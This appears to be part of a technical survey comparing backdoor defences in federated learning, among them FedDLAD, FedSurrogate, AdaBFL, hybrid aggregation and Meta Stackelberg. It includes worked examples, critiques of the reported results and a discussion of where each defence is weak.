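### FedDLAD: exclude, reverse, pardon

The server in the defence of Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FedDLAD*, first gives every client a connectivity-based outlier factor (COF). This measure comes from *Enhancing Effectiveness of Outlier Detections for Low Density Patterns* (2002), and Tang, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Capabilities of outlier detection schemes in large datasets, framework and methodologies*, give its full definition. Starting from a point $p$, it builds a chain through the $k$ nearest neighbours of $p$, each time adding the neighbour closest to any point already in the chain. If $e_i$ is the length of the $i$-th link, then

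$$\text{ac}(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2(k+1-i)}{k(k+1)}\, e_i, \qquad \text{COF}(p) = \frac{\text{ac}(p)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N(p)} \text{ac}(o)},$$

where $N(p)$ is the set of neighbours. Early links count most, so a point that lies far from its nearest neighbour gets a high value. A point that is as well connected as its neighbours gets a value near 1.

FedDLAD computes this factor from the cosine distances between local models and splits the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group. Three more steps follow:

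1. For each weight, the server finds the first and third quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of all clients' updates, trusted or not. It reverses the sign of any value outside the range from $Q_1 - \mu(Q_3-Q_1)$ to $Q_3 + \mu(Q_3-Q_1)$.
2. It averages the trusted group's corrected updates to get a reference, and computes the cosine similarity of each untrusted update to that reference.
3. It pardons up to $n$ untrusted clients with the highest similarities, provided these are above zero, and adds their similarity-weighted average to the reference. The reference counts once for each trusted client and the pardoned average once for each pardoned client.

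Ding and colleagues give no values for $\mu$, $n$ or the COF cut-off. In Almardeny and Bouman's *Source code for pyod.models.cof*, a public Python implementation of COF, the user sets the share of points to flag, which is 10% by default. If FedDLAD's server also flagged a preset share of clients, its operator would have to guess what share is malicious, and the server would exclude at least one client in every round, even without an attack.

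### One honest outlier and one hidden attacker

In this invented round, the global model is zero, $k = 3$ and $\mu = 1.5$. The second coordinate reflects differences in the clients' data, such as the language they type in, and the third carries the backdoor.

| Client | Update | COF | After the quartile check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | (10, 2, 0.1) | 1.08 | unchanged |
| 2, honest | (11, 1, −0.1) | 0.95 | unchanged |
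| 3, honest | (12, 0, 0) | 0.90 | unchanged |
| 4, honest | (9, −1, 0.1) | 1.10 | unchanged |
| 5, honest | (8, −2, −0.1) | 1.42 | unchanged |
| 6, honest, types in Welsh | (6, 8, 0) | 26.7 | (6, −8, 0) |
| 7, malicious | (10, 0, 1) | 0.93 | (10, 0, −1) |

Client 6's chain has links of 0.255, 0.006 and 0.004. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, their weighted sum is 0.130, about 27 times the average for its neighbours, so the server puts client 6 in the untrusted group. The attacker has a lower value than five of the six honest clients, and the server puts it in the trusted group.

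The quartile check then catches the attacker, because its third coordinate is far outside the range −0.275 to 0.325. But the check also covers the untrusted group, and client 6's second coordinate is outside the range −3.5 to 4.5, so the server reverses that coordinate too. Client 6 still has a similarity of 0.6 to the reference, and the server pardons the client.

| Updates averaged | Result |
|---|---|
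| All seven, no defence | (9.43, 1.14, 0.14) |
| Trusted group after the quartile check | (10.00, 0.00, −0.17) |
| The same, with client 6 pardoned | (9.43, −1.14, −0.14) |
| Honest clients only | (9.33, 1.33, 0.00) |

FedDLAD turns the backdoor coordinate negative, as intended. The pardon restores client 6's contribution to the first coordinate, but client 6's Welsh update now makes the model worse at Welsh. Leaving the client out would have done less harm to Welsh. In a real network, an unusual client's differences may be spread over many weights and mostly stay inside the range, so the pardon could work better than here. Average accuracy could rise while the model got worse at Welsh, so it isn't enough to tell whether the pardon works.

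### FedDLAD's tests

Ding and colleagues used 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and selected half in each round. With non-IID data (Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.5$), attack success on MNIST, clothing images, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 was between 81% and 100% without a defence and between 0.3% and 4.4% with FedDLAD. Main-task accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

With IID data on CIFAR-10, attack success was 3.3% for a full trigger, 0.2% for a distributed trigger, and 0.2% for model replacement with projected gradient descent. FLAME did slightly better against the full trigger (0.9%), but its accuracy was about one to two points lower in the first two tests.

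The ablation adds the layers in order. These are the non-IID results, with attack success first and accuracy second.

| Layers | Clothing images | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COF only | 96.3% / 87.0% | 85.6% / 88.6% | 50.0% / 73.3% |
| COF and quartile check | 1.8% / 86.7% | 1.8% / 89.3% | 8.2% / 74.4% |
| All three | 3.5% / 87.7% | 0.5% / 90.4% | 4.7% / 76.2% |

COF alone hardly helped on two of the three datasets, possibly in part because of colluding attackers. If five malicious models lie equally close together and $k = 5$, each has the other four among its five neighbours, and all five have the same chaining distance. Their COF then can't exceed $5/4$, however far they are from the honest clients. Tang and colleagues found a related weakness when no setting of COF separated a line of 20 evenly spaced outliers from a disc of 180 ordinary points beside it. Attackers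 who poison their data to different degrees, as in the model-alignment attack on FLAME, might form a similar line.

The quartile check provided most of the protection and might have done as well without COF, but Ding and colleagues did not test it alone. Reversing the sign of outlying values was essential. When the server set them to zero or the median instead, attack success stayed above 40% even on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 2.4% across four datasets with reversal. The check probably catches only part of a backdoor, and the reversed values offset the rest.

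Pardoning raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points with non-IID data. Accuracy also rose with IID data, by two points on CIFAR-10. Attack success sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but the changes were no larger than the differences between the full defence's results in this ablation and in the main experiments. Ding and colleagues don't report how many honest clients COF excluded, or how many of the pardoned clients were honest.

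### FedSurrogate: finding the layers to check

FedSurrogate looks for layers on which clients disagree. For each layer $\ell$, the server calculates the average cosine distance between clients' updates to that layer,

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^\ell, \Delta_j^\ell)\big),$$

and selects the five layers with the highest values. MESAS measures every layer, whereas FedSurrogate concentrates on these five, which it chooses afresh in each round. Honest clients with different data also disagree, so a high $d_\ell$ need not come from an attack. The network used for MNIST and clothing images has only four layers, so the selection probably had no effect there unless Abacha and colleagues counted weights and biases separately.

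The server runs HDBSCAN on the selected layers, trusts the cluster that holds more than half of the clients and treats the rest as suspects. It then scores everyone on a fixed set of middle and late layers. If $g_j$ is client $j$'s update to those layers and $g^*$ is the average update, the score is

$$\hat s_j = \cos(g_j - g^*,\ g^*),$$

rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over rounds. The server demotes trusted clients whose scores are unusually high, using the quartile rule with a factor of 1.5. It rescues suspects whose scores are no higher than 0.4 or the suspects' median, whichever is lower.

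Abacha and colleagues describe a high score as a sign of an honest client, but these rules treat it as suspicious. The rules make sense if attackers move farther than honest clients in the average direction. They may well have done so in the experiments, where malicious clients trained for five passes per round and honest ones for two. If 16 honest updates have length 1 in that direction and four malicious ones have length 2.5, the average is 1.3. The attackers are ahead of the average and get high scores, while the honest clients are behind it. An attacker who trained for only two passes might not stand out in this way.

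Suppose the clustering leaves nine suspects, four malicious with scores around 0.8 and five honest with scores between 0.1 and 0.3. The median is the highest honest score, so all five honest clients return and no attacker does.

### Substituting layers instead of dropping updates

For each client still flagged as malicious, the server finds the trusted or rescued client with the most similar selected layers. It copies that donor's five selected layers into the flagged model and leaves the other layers unchanged. In the final average, trusted clients have weight 1, rescued clients 0.7 and the patched models 0.3. An honest client flagged by mistake therefore keeps some influence instead of being excluded entirely.

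A patched attacker also keeps contributing its remaining layers. With 16 trusted honest clients and four patched attackers, the attackers' remaining layers have $1.2/17.2$, or 7%, of the total weight, compared with zero if the attackers were excluded. Any part of the backdoor outside the five selected layers therefore still enters the global model.

Substitution can also increase the influence of an attacker the server missed. Suppose the server catches three of four attackers and trusts the fourth. If they share a backdoor, the fourth is probably the closest donor for the other three, so the server copies the fourth's selected layers into all of them. The malicious version of those layers then has $1.9/17.9$, or 10.6%, of the weight, compared with 5.9% if the server had excluded the three.

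### FedSurrogate's results

The main tests used 20 clients, all taking part in each of 100 rounds, with Dirichlet $\alpha = 0.5$. Four clients were malicious and poisoned 30% of their data. The attacks were a full patch, a distributed patch and Neurotoxin. Accuracies in the table are averages over the three attacks, and ranges show the lowest and highest results.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, FedSurrogate | Accuracy, FLAME | Attack success, FedSurrogate | Honest clients flagged, FedSurrogate |
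|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.08–0.11% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Clothing images | 90.1% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 0.14–0.18% | 1.1–1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 87.7% | 83.3% | 1.6–2.1% | 5.2–9.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 66.7% | 56.8% | 0.2–0.3% | 2.3–7.9% |

Abacha and colleagues summarise their results as attack success below 2.1% and accuracy within three percentage points of plain averaging. The first claim holds for these tests, but the average accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 is 3.07 points. They also claim the lowest false-exclusion rate in every case, but against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold flagged only 1.0% of honest clients and still caught 99.8% of attackers.

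FLAME flagged 31% to 32% of honest clients throughout. Abacha and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to this, but the noise it adds probably matters more on CIFAR-100. FLAME's accuracy there was 13 points below plain averaging with non-IID data and still 11.5 points below with IID data, where losing five honest clients should have little effect.

The two papers report very different attack success rates against FLAME. On CIFAR-10, with the same $\alpha$ and the same share of malicious clients, Ding and colleagues measured 78.3%, while Abacha and colleagues measured an average of 1.8%. The networks and the number of clients per round differed, and neither paper isolates the cause.

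In FedSurrogate's ablation on CIFAR-10, the rescue step gave the largest gain in accuracy, 1.56 points. Choosing donors by Euclidean instead of cosine distance lowered accuracy by more, 2.06 points, which is surprising because donor models have a weight of only 0.3. Some of these differences may be variation between runs. Lowering the rescue threshold from 0.4 to 0.1 raised the share of honest clients flagged from 3.7% to 24.7%. Abacha and colleagues chose 0.4 by checking which clients were really malicious, which a server can't do.

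### Can an attacker use the way back?

FedDLAD is more likely to pardon attackers than honest clients if the attackers are well disguised. In the invented round, the attacker's similarity to the reference is 0.99 even after the sign reversal, while the Welsh client's is 0.6. If both were in the untrusted group and the server pardoned only one client, it would choose the attacker. Protection would then depend on whether the quartile check had already reversed the backdoor.

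An attacker who knows the check can stay inside its range. In the earlier example with 10 million weights, honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so with $\mu = 1.5$ the limits lie about 0.019 from the median. An attacker could set 50,000 weights to 0.018 above the median without triggering a reversal. If more than a quarter of the updates in a round carry the same large change, $Q_3$ is itself a malicious value, and the range widens to include the attackers' values. Ding and colleagues tested up to 50% malicious clients, and attack success on CIFAR-10 was at most 8.6%. However, that test used only IID data, where COF alone already works. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the quartile check or the pardon.

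Abacha and colleagues also tried three harder attacks with 20% malicious clients. The first poisons only the layers a backdoor needs most. The second trains each malicious update to point in the same direction as an honest one, layer by layer. The third does this while poisoning only a few layers. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rates were 1.1%, 1.3% and 2.5%, respectively. The first attack did more damage through false exclusions. The server flagged 16.4% of honest clients, and accuracy fell to 84.7%.

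These attacks test the clustering more than the rescue step. None of them aims for a low rescue score, although that would help the attacker. If the median score among the suspects is 0.4 or less, the server rescues at least half of them, even if they are all malicious. The results also omit attack success rates without a defence, so some of these attacks may have been weak to begin with. FedSurrogate did fail against an ordinary patch trigger when many clients were malicious. Attack success was 15.3% with 40% of clients malicious and 74.9% with 45%.

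ARGUS, a defence by Biswas and colleagues for training without a server, uses stronger evidence for readmission. Each participant tries to reconstruct a trigger from a suspicious update, then compares it with the triggers that the sender's other neighbours found. The triggers should be similar if the update contains a real backdoor and unrelated if it is honest but one-sided, so the participant accepts the update unless enough neighbours found similar triggers. The method works best when the trigger is a small image patch, and it requires participants to hold some data of their own, which a federated server usually lacks.

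## Weighting several defences during training: AdaBFL and related designs

FedDLAD and FedSurrogate, like FLAME and the other fixed sequences, take the same steps in every round. This suits an attacker who behaves the same way throughout, but attackers can change tactics during training, and separate groups can use different tactics in the same round. Several recent designs therefore let the server adjust the weight of each defence as training proceeds.

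### What the weights respond to

The simplest version runs several aggregation rules $F_1, \dots, F_m$ on the same updates and mixes their results:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j^t\, F_j(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n), \qquad \alpha_j^t \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_j^t = 1.$$

A fixed mixture keeps the weights $\alpha_j$ constant, while an adaptive one changes them from round to round. A server that picks one rule per round sets that rule's weight to 1 and the others to 0.

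Weighting several defences gives the attacker an easier task than a chain of filters does. A malicious update has to pass every filter in a chain where any flag excludes it, but in a weighted mixture it only has to get past one rule to put part of the backdoor into the model. That part grows with the rule's weight.

The server therefore has to give less weight to the rules that the attacker has evaded, which is hard if it judges rules by their performance on the main task. Suppose three rules return (0.9, 0), (1.0, 0.1) and (1.1, 0.3), where the first coordinate is progress on the main task and the second is the backdoor. Equal weights give (1.0, 0.13). If the server favours the third rule because it makes the most progress, and changes the weights to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the result is (1.03, 0.18), which improves the main task slightly but increases the backdoor by about a third.

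*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) argues for an aggregation rule that keeps refining itself according to the model's observed performance. This kind of feedback works better against attackers who want to ruin the model, since the damage lowers measured performance. If a backdoor leaves performance unchanged, the feedback can't help the rule correct for it.

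Adaptive weighting of clients is older than adaptive weighting of defences. AFA, from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019), re-estimates in every round how likely each client is to send good updates, and blocks clients with a bad record. According to the paper, subtler or less aggressive attacks might still get through. In FLAME's comparison, AFA stopped the backdoor on only one of three datasets. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) learn the clients' weights alongside the model, with a constraint that pushes many of the weights to zero.

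A third option is to change the average only when an update looks anomalous. Alhelou, Singh and Wang write in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT* that existing defences typically force a trade-off between security and efficiency. FedTether, the defence in *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), has a "dead-zone" in which no update looks anomalous and the defence is exactly federated averaging, so honest clients lose nothing. This also helps a well-disguised attacker, whose update enters the average at full weight. The paper also identifies conditions in which FedTether's fixed and adaptive variants are statistically equivalent, so changing the weights doesn't always help.

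### AdaBFL

Tang, Liu and Huang (2026) criticise earlier methods because some protect unevenly against different types of attack and others need a dataset on the server. Their method, AdaBFL, has three layers and adjusts the weights of its defence algorithms to counter complex attacks. They report that it outperformed comparable algorithms in experiments on several datasets.

AdaBFL also has a convergence result for non-convex losses and non-IID data. A non-convex loss can have many local minima, as it does for neural networks, so theorems of this type usually show that training reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, which may not be the best model. Allowing non-IID data improves on Krum's original guarantee, but a model can still converge on the main task while containing a backdoor, as with Bulyan and nearest-neighbour mixing.

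Tang, Liu and Huang describe the threat as corrupted models that manipulate the system, which covers both backdoors and attacks that only degrade accuracy. Low error rates on ordinary inputs would be evidence of protection only against attacks on accuracy.

### Choosing among rules in every round

In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) study defence when the server has no information about the attackers' methods or number. They review eight aggregation rules and argue that many rules presented as general rely on hidden assumptions. For example, a rule that checks the length of updates relies on attackers changing that length.

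Their proposal comes in two versions. Hybrid-R needs a small reference dataset $\mathcal{D}_0$, which had 100 examples in the experiments. In each round the server tries every rule, measures the loss $R$ of each resulting model on the reference data, and keeps the best:

$$f^{(k)} = \arg\min_{f_j}\ R\big[\,w^{(k)} - \eta_g f_j(\Delta^{(k)});\ \mathcal{D}_0\big].$$

The minus sign is there because this paper defines an update as the old model minus the new one.

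Hybrid-NR works without reference data. The server again runs every rule on the clients' updates, then passes the results to a final rule as if they were updates from a smaller set of clients. For the final rule, Yue and colleagues use FreqFed, which applies a cosine transform to each vector, keeps the low frequencies, clusters them with HDBSCAN and averages the largest cluster. In their formula, the earlier rules work in parallel on the same raw updates, and only the final rule receives processed input. The design therefore differs from the cascade they compare it to, in which each filter receives a cleaner signal from the one before.

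In the parallel arrangement, each defence starts from the full set of updates, so no early filter can remove the honest majority that a later one needs. The final rule, however, depends on a majority among the defences. If five of eight rules let the same backdoor through, their results may well form the largest cluster, and FreqFed would then discard the three that worked. Whether the rules miss the same backdoors therefore matters as much as it does in a vote among filters.

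Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and DnC (a filter that looks for outliers along the direction of greatest variation) also take the number of attackers as an input. This server doesn't have that number, so using any of these rules requires a guess.

### What the hybrid tests measured

Yue and colleagues ran 30 clients for 100 rounds on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of human movements, all with non-IID data. Four of their six attacks only degrade accuracy: inner product manipulation, Min-Max, relocated orthogonal perturbation and sign flipping. The other two, 3DFed and Neurotoxin, plant backdoors.

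No single rule did best in every test, and each had a weakness. Centred clipping limits each update's distance from a running average of past updates. The orthogonal attack exploits that average, and centred clipping failed completely against it on all three datasets. On clothing images, DnC resisted three of the accuracy attacks as long as fewer than half of the clients were malicious, but it did not resist the two backdoor attacks. FreqFed failed against the orthogonal attack when only 10% of clients were malicious.

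The hybrids were not always the best defence, but they avoided the worst failures. Averaged over the attacks on the two image datasets, their "attack impact" stayed well below 10% with 30% to 50% malicious clients. In a second scenario, half of the attackers used Neurotoxin and the other half used an accuracy attack. FreqFed resisted Neurotoxin and inner product manipulation separately but failed when they were combined, because its clustering broke down. Hybrid-NR withstood the combination even though FreqFed is its last step, which suggests that the earlier rules had removed enough of the attack. In a third scenario, the attackers switched tactics between rounds, and the impact on both hybrids again stayed low.

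These are encouraging results for protecting accuracy. For backdoors they are much weaker, because of how the paper defines attack impact:

$$I = |\psi_o - \psi^*|,$$

where $\psi_o$ is test accuracy without an attack and $\psi^*$ is test accuracy under attack. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged has an impact of zero, however often its trigger works.

Some of the reported figures fit this definition poorly. Neurotoxin had an impact of over 40% on Balance, a rule that accepts updates close to a reference update. A backdoor that lowered ordinary accuracy by 40 points would be easy to notice. Either the attack as tested also severely reduced performance on the main task, or the backdoor figures don't follow the stated definition. Without separate attack success rates, a low impact doesn't show that either hybrid removed a backdoor.

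Hybrid-R's selection step is another reason for doubt, because the server picks the rule with the lowest reference loss even if the backdoor survives. Suppose one rule excludes all the attackers and several honest clients, giving a reference loss of 0.42, while another keeps every client and gives 0.40 with the backdoor intact. The server would choose the second rule, although always using the first would have been safer. An attacker who knew this would look for the rule that is easiest to evade without harming accuracy. None of the six attacks targets the selection step.

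Reusing 100 examples in every round can also cause overfitting, which Yue and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why reference data sometimes didn't help. Against Min-Max on CIFAR-10, Hybrid-R could do worse than Hybrid-NR, which has no reference data. The extra computing time is a smaller drawback. On CIFAR-10 the hybrids took 1.3 and 1.6 seconds, while Krum, DnC and FreqFed each took between 0.25 and 0.41 seconds. The paper also introduces an attack on accuracy that raised the impact by 5% to 15% over existing attacks and remained effective against the hybrid defence.

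### The server as first mover

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to set the defences instead of using a fixed criterion such as reference loss. It models federated learning as a Stackelberg game, in which the server first commits to a defence and the attacker then picks the best attack against it. The game is also Bayesian, because the server doesn't know which type of attacker it faces and has only a probability for each type. A type covers the attacker's aim, its method and details such as the trigger and target label.

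The defence works in three stages:

1. Before real training begins, the server plays the game many times in a simulated federation and learns a starting policy.
2. During real training, it adjusts that policy in response to the updates it receives.
3. At the end, it applies a post-training defence to the finished model, such as pruning or NeuroClip, which limits how strongly neurons can respond.

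In each round, the policy uses the global model to choose three numbers that together control the aggregation and the post-training defence. The server also evaluates a repaired copy of the model in every round, so the policy can learn settings that work well with the repair. Training continues from the unrepaired model, and clients get the repaired version only when they leave or training ends, so the repair can't disturb later rounds.

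The simulation needs data, so Li and colleagues assume that the server holds a small random sample of the clients' data (100 examples for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10). They train a generative model on this sample to produce as much imitation data as the simulated clients need. The simulated attackers learn by trial and error with a reward (reinforcement learning). If the real trigger is unknown, another generative network produces triggers that are as damaging as possible.

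### The equilibrium in plain words

In an ordinary Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, the server chooses the one policy that does best on average over all attacker types, given that each type responds as well as it can. That policy stays fixed, even when the attacker's behaviour reveals its type. The meta-Stackelberg equilibrium takes the later adjustment into account. The server chooses the starting policy that will do best on average after it has taken one learning step in response to what it observes, while each attacker responds as well as it can to the adjusted policy. In symbols, the server solves

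$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J_D(\theta + \eta \hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau),\ \phi^*_\xi,\ \xi)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the starting policy, $\xi$ is the attacker's type, $\phi^*_\xi$ is that type's best response, $\tau$ is the observed course of training, and $J_D$ is the server's total reward. The term $\eta\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau)$ is the learning step.

In a simple example, a defence has one setting between 0 and 1. The best value is 0.2 against one attack and 0.8 against another, the two attacks are equally likely, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. The best fixed value is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.09 against either attack. If the server can move the setting halfway from 0.5 to the best value once training starts, it ends at 0.35 or 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.0225. But this gain depends on feedback that moves the setting in the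 right direction. If the second attack is a backdoor that the server's measurements don't detect, the setting may move towards 0.2 instead.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Li and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm finds an approximate first-order equilibrium. At such a point, neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$, to first order, by changing its policy slightly. This condition is necessary for a full equilibrium but not sufficient, because a large change might still benefit one side. The algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples in each, so making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller requires about a million times as many samples in total.

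The theorem covers pre-training in the simulated game and doesn't bound the attack success rate in the real federation. It applies to a version of the algorithm that needs more computation than the simplified one used in the experiments. It assumes that rewards change smoothly with the policies and that the gradient estimates are well behaved. It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out flat spots away from the best response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this condition lacks theoretical justification here and cite experiments supporting it.

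The game must also be strictly competitive, an assumption that is harder to reconcile with backdoors. The two rewards must satisfy $r_D = c\,r_A + d$ with $c < 0$, so whatever helps the attacker hurts the server. This holds for an attacker who wants to ruin the model. But the paper defines the server's reward as the negative of the loss on honest data, so two models with the same honest loss give the server the same reward, even if the trigger works 5% of the time on one and 95% on the other. The attacker's reward differs greatly between them, so no constants $c < 0$ and $d$ can fit both. In practice the server also uses simulated triggers to estimate its reward, which should bring the game closer to the assumption if the simulated triggers resemble the real one.

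### Results on attacks seen in pre-training

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 selected per round. Five clients were malicious in the standard backdoor attack, 20 in the distributed backdoor attack and 10 in the attacks on accuracy. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the main-task accuracy. "Clipped median" combines clipping with the coordinate-wise median. The last column is the learned defence, pre-trained on non-adaptive attacks.

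| Attack | Plain average | FLTrust | FLTrust + NeuroClip | Clipped median | Learned defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% / 70.8% | 10.7% / 71.4% | 10.6% / 71.0% | 12.1% / 52.8% | 10.0% / 70.5% |
| Standard backdoor | 100% / 71.4% | 100% / 71.5% | 10.6% / 71.0% | 53.4% / 52.0% | 1.4% / 71.1% |
| Distributed backdoor | 78.2% / 70.1% | 80.5% / 70.1% | 99.5% / 66.2% | 62.6% / 49.4% | 28.4% / 67.0% |
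| Standard backdoor and accuracy attack | 82.2% / 31.0% | 100% / 69.1% | 2.7% / 68.2% | 57.8% / 51.0% | 0.3% / 69.5% |
| Distributed backdoor and accuracy attack | 18.2% / 11.2% | 76.2% / 70.1% | 84.2% / 60.3% | 63.4% / 48.4% | 21.4% / 69.3% |

The learned defence did well, especially against mixed attacks. It did worst against the distributed backdoor, where more than a quarter of triggered inputs were still classified as the attacker intended. The 18.2% for plain averaging in the last row doesn't indicate a successful defence, because that model could barely classify anything.

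The effect of the fixed combination depended heavily on the attack. Adding NeuroClip to FLTrust nearly eliminated the standard backdoor but raised the distributed backdoor's success rate from 80.5% to 99.5%. The standard-backdoor figure needs caution because the results for FLTrust with NeuroClip match those with no attack to four decimal places, which could be a copying error.

Li and colleagues also helped the fixed combinations by choosing the clipping thresholds that best balanced accuracy and attack success, which a server without the trigger couldn't measure. But the learned defence had a larger advantage, because its pre-training included every attack in the table. In the paper's further experiments, neither pre-training alone nor adaptation from a random start was enough.

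### How unknown were the "unknown" attacks?

An earlier version of the work, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes between uncertain and unknown attacks. Uncertain attacks are included in pre-training, though the server can't be sure of facing them, while unknown attacks are absent from pre-training.

In the main test on unknown attacks, Li and colleagues pre-trained a policy only against attackers that use reinforcement learning, then exposed it to local model poisoning, an established attack on accuracy. The policy adapted quickly and did only slightly worse than one that had been exposed to this attack before. In the reverse test, a policy pre-trained on fixed attacks adapted slowly to a learning attacker on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10.

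So preparation against a strong attacker carried over to a weaker one, but not the other way round. Both attacks in the successful test aim to reduce accuracy by sending harmful updates, so the policy faced a new method with a familiar aim. A learning attacker that can send any update could in principle discover something close to local model poisoning. Li and colleagues write that a real attack outside the simulated set is "presumably similar to a known type" in it. The results with varying numbers of malicious clients are even less surprising, because the simulations covered every multiple of 5% from 5% to 50%, and the real runs used 20%, 30% and 40%.

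Their theory makes the dependence on similarity explicit. For a fixed starting policy, the difference between its reward against a new attack and its average reward against the simulated ones is at most

$$2\eta G^2 A + (1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1})\,B.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning step size, $G$ bounds the gradients, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $H$ is the number of rounds. The distances $A$ and $B$ measure how much training runs under the new attack differ from those under the simulated attacks. $A$ is the average distance from the individual simulated attacks, and $B$ is the distance from an equal mixture of them. Both use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

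This distance compares whole training runs, so small differences add up. Suppose the new attacker has a 5% chance in each round of doing something no simulated attacker ever does. After 100 rounds, 99.4% of its runs contain at least one such move, so the distance is at least 0.994 out of 1. If rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, the second term alone then allows almost any result. The bound is informative only for attacks that are nearly indistinguishable from the simulated ones over all of training.

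Backdoors with an unknown trigger were the hardest test. The server knew the target label and pre-trained against generated worst-case triggers, but the real attacker used a different fixed pattern, and attack success still reached nearly 50% by the end of training. When the server knew the trigger but not the label, the defence was unstable because the policy sometimes guarded against the wrong label. The defence eliminated the backdoor only when the server knew both and could simulate with the clients' real data. Even the unknown trigger was an image pattern like the generated ones, so a semantic backdoor, such as labelling purple cars as birds, would presumably be further from anything in the simulation.

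Li and colleagues got better results by improving the server's reward estimates during training. To do this, the server reconstructed approximate client data from the updates and reverse-engineered possible triggers from the model. This reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70%. But federated learning is supposed to stop the server from reconstructing client data. The server blurs the examples to protect privacy only after it has recovered them, and secure aggregation would block that recovery.

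Timing could be another weakness. In the experiments, the server adapted its policy for a fixed period, which was 100 of the 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10. If that period comes at the start, an attacker could behave honestly until it ends and then begin poisoning. The policy would still respond to the state of the global model, but the server would no longer adapt it.

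## Defences at different stages of training and use

A defence can act on clients' data before training, on their updates as they reach the server, on the global model after averaging, or on inputs once the model is in use. Li and colleagues' learned defence controls aggregation and also repairs the finished model, whereas most earlier designs act only on the updates. Each stage provides different evidence, so a check at one stage may catch an attacker who evades a check at another.

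A malicious client might put stickers on photographs of stop signs, label the photographs as speed limit signs, and train until its update looks ordinary. The server's filters would find nothing, but the stickers might still be detected in the training images, or later on the signs the attacker wants the model to misread. Another attacker might keep clean data and edit the weights by hand. Checking the data would not reveal this attack, but checking the update or the merged model might.

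*FLGUARD* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the first version of FLAME, shows two layers of defence failing under opposite conditions. On device traffic, the filter alone identified malicious models reliably only when more than 13% of their data was poisoned. Clipping and noise alone removed the backdoor below that level but became less effective as the poisoned share rose. Using both layers together kept attack success near 0% at every poisoning level tested.

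### Cleaning data on the client: FL-PBM

In *FL-PBM*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues have every client clean its own images before training. The cleaning program handles one class at a time:

1. It adds the same harmless pattern, called a benign trigger, to every image in the class to create a common baseline.
2. It uses PCA to reduce each image to two coordinates.
3. It fits two overlapping clouds of points to the result, assigns each image to the more probable cloud, and treats the smaller group as suspicious.
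4. It accepts the split only if the groups are clearly separate, then removes the benign trigger.
5. It deletes the suspicious images and blurs parts of the remaining images that lie closest to them.

The clouds in step 3 form a Gaussian mixture,

$$p(z) = \sum_{q=1}^{2} w_q\, N(z \mid \mu_q, \Sigma_q),$$

where $w_q$ is a cloud's share of the images, $\mu_q$ its centre and $\Sigma_q$ its spread and shape. Like K-means with $K = 2$, this method can split a class into two groups even if every image is clean. Step 4 is a safeguard against that. For each image, the program takes the average distance $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the other group, and calculates the silhouette value

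$$\psi = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average over all images must exceed 0.9. If $a$ is 1, $b$ must be more than 10, so the program acts only on groups that are very far apart.

The blurring in step 5 is for poisoned images that ended up in the larger group. The program uses the first principal component of the deleted images to estimate where the trigger is, and blurs only those pixels. It blurs images more strongly the closer they are to the centre of the deleted group.

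Two of these steps may do less than intended. If the program adds an identical pattern to every image, PCA removes it by subtracting the mean, so the benign trigger has an effect only if it covers existing pixels. The subtraction could also cause the blurring to miss a trigger that looks the same in all the deleted images. Such a trigger contributes no variation, so their first principal component would show where the images differ instead.

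### FL-PBM's results and its trusted hardware

Wehbi and colleagues tested the method on ten classes each of German and Belgian traffic signs, with 30% of the selected clients malicious. These clients poisoned 30% to 70% of the images in a source class. The trigger was a half-transparent triangle with 5-pixel sides in the corner of the image. "Several triggers" in the table means that different triggers led to the same target class.

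| Signs and data | Triggers | Attack success, early | Attack success, round 200 | Accuracy, round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, IID | One | under 10% | about 5% | over 93% |
| German, IID | Several | under 15% | under 5% | over 93% |
| German, non-IID | One | near 0% | near 0% | about 90% |
| German, non-IID | Several | under 25% | near 0% | over 86% |
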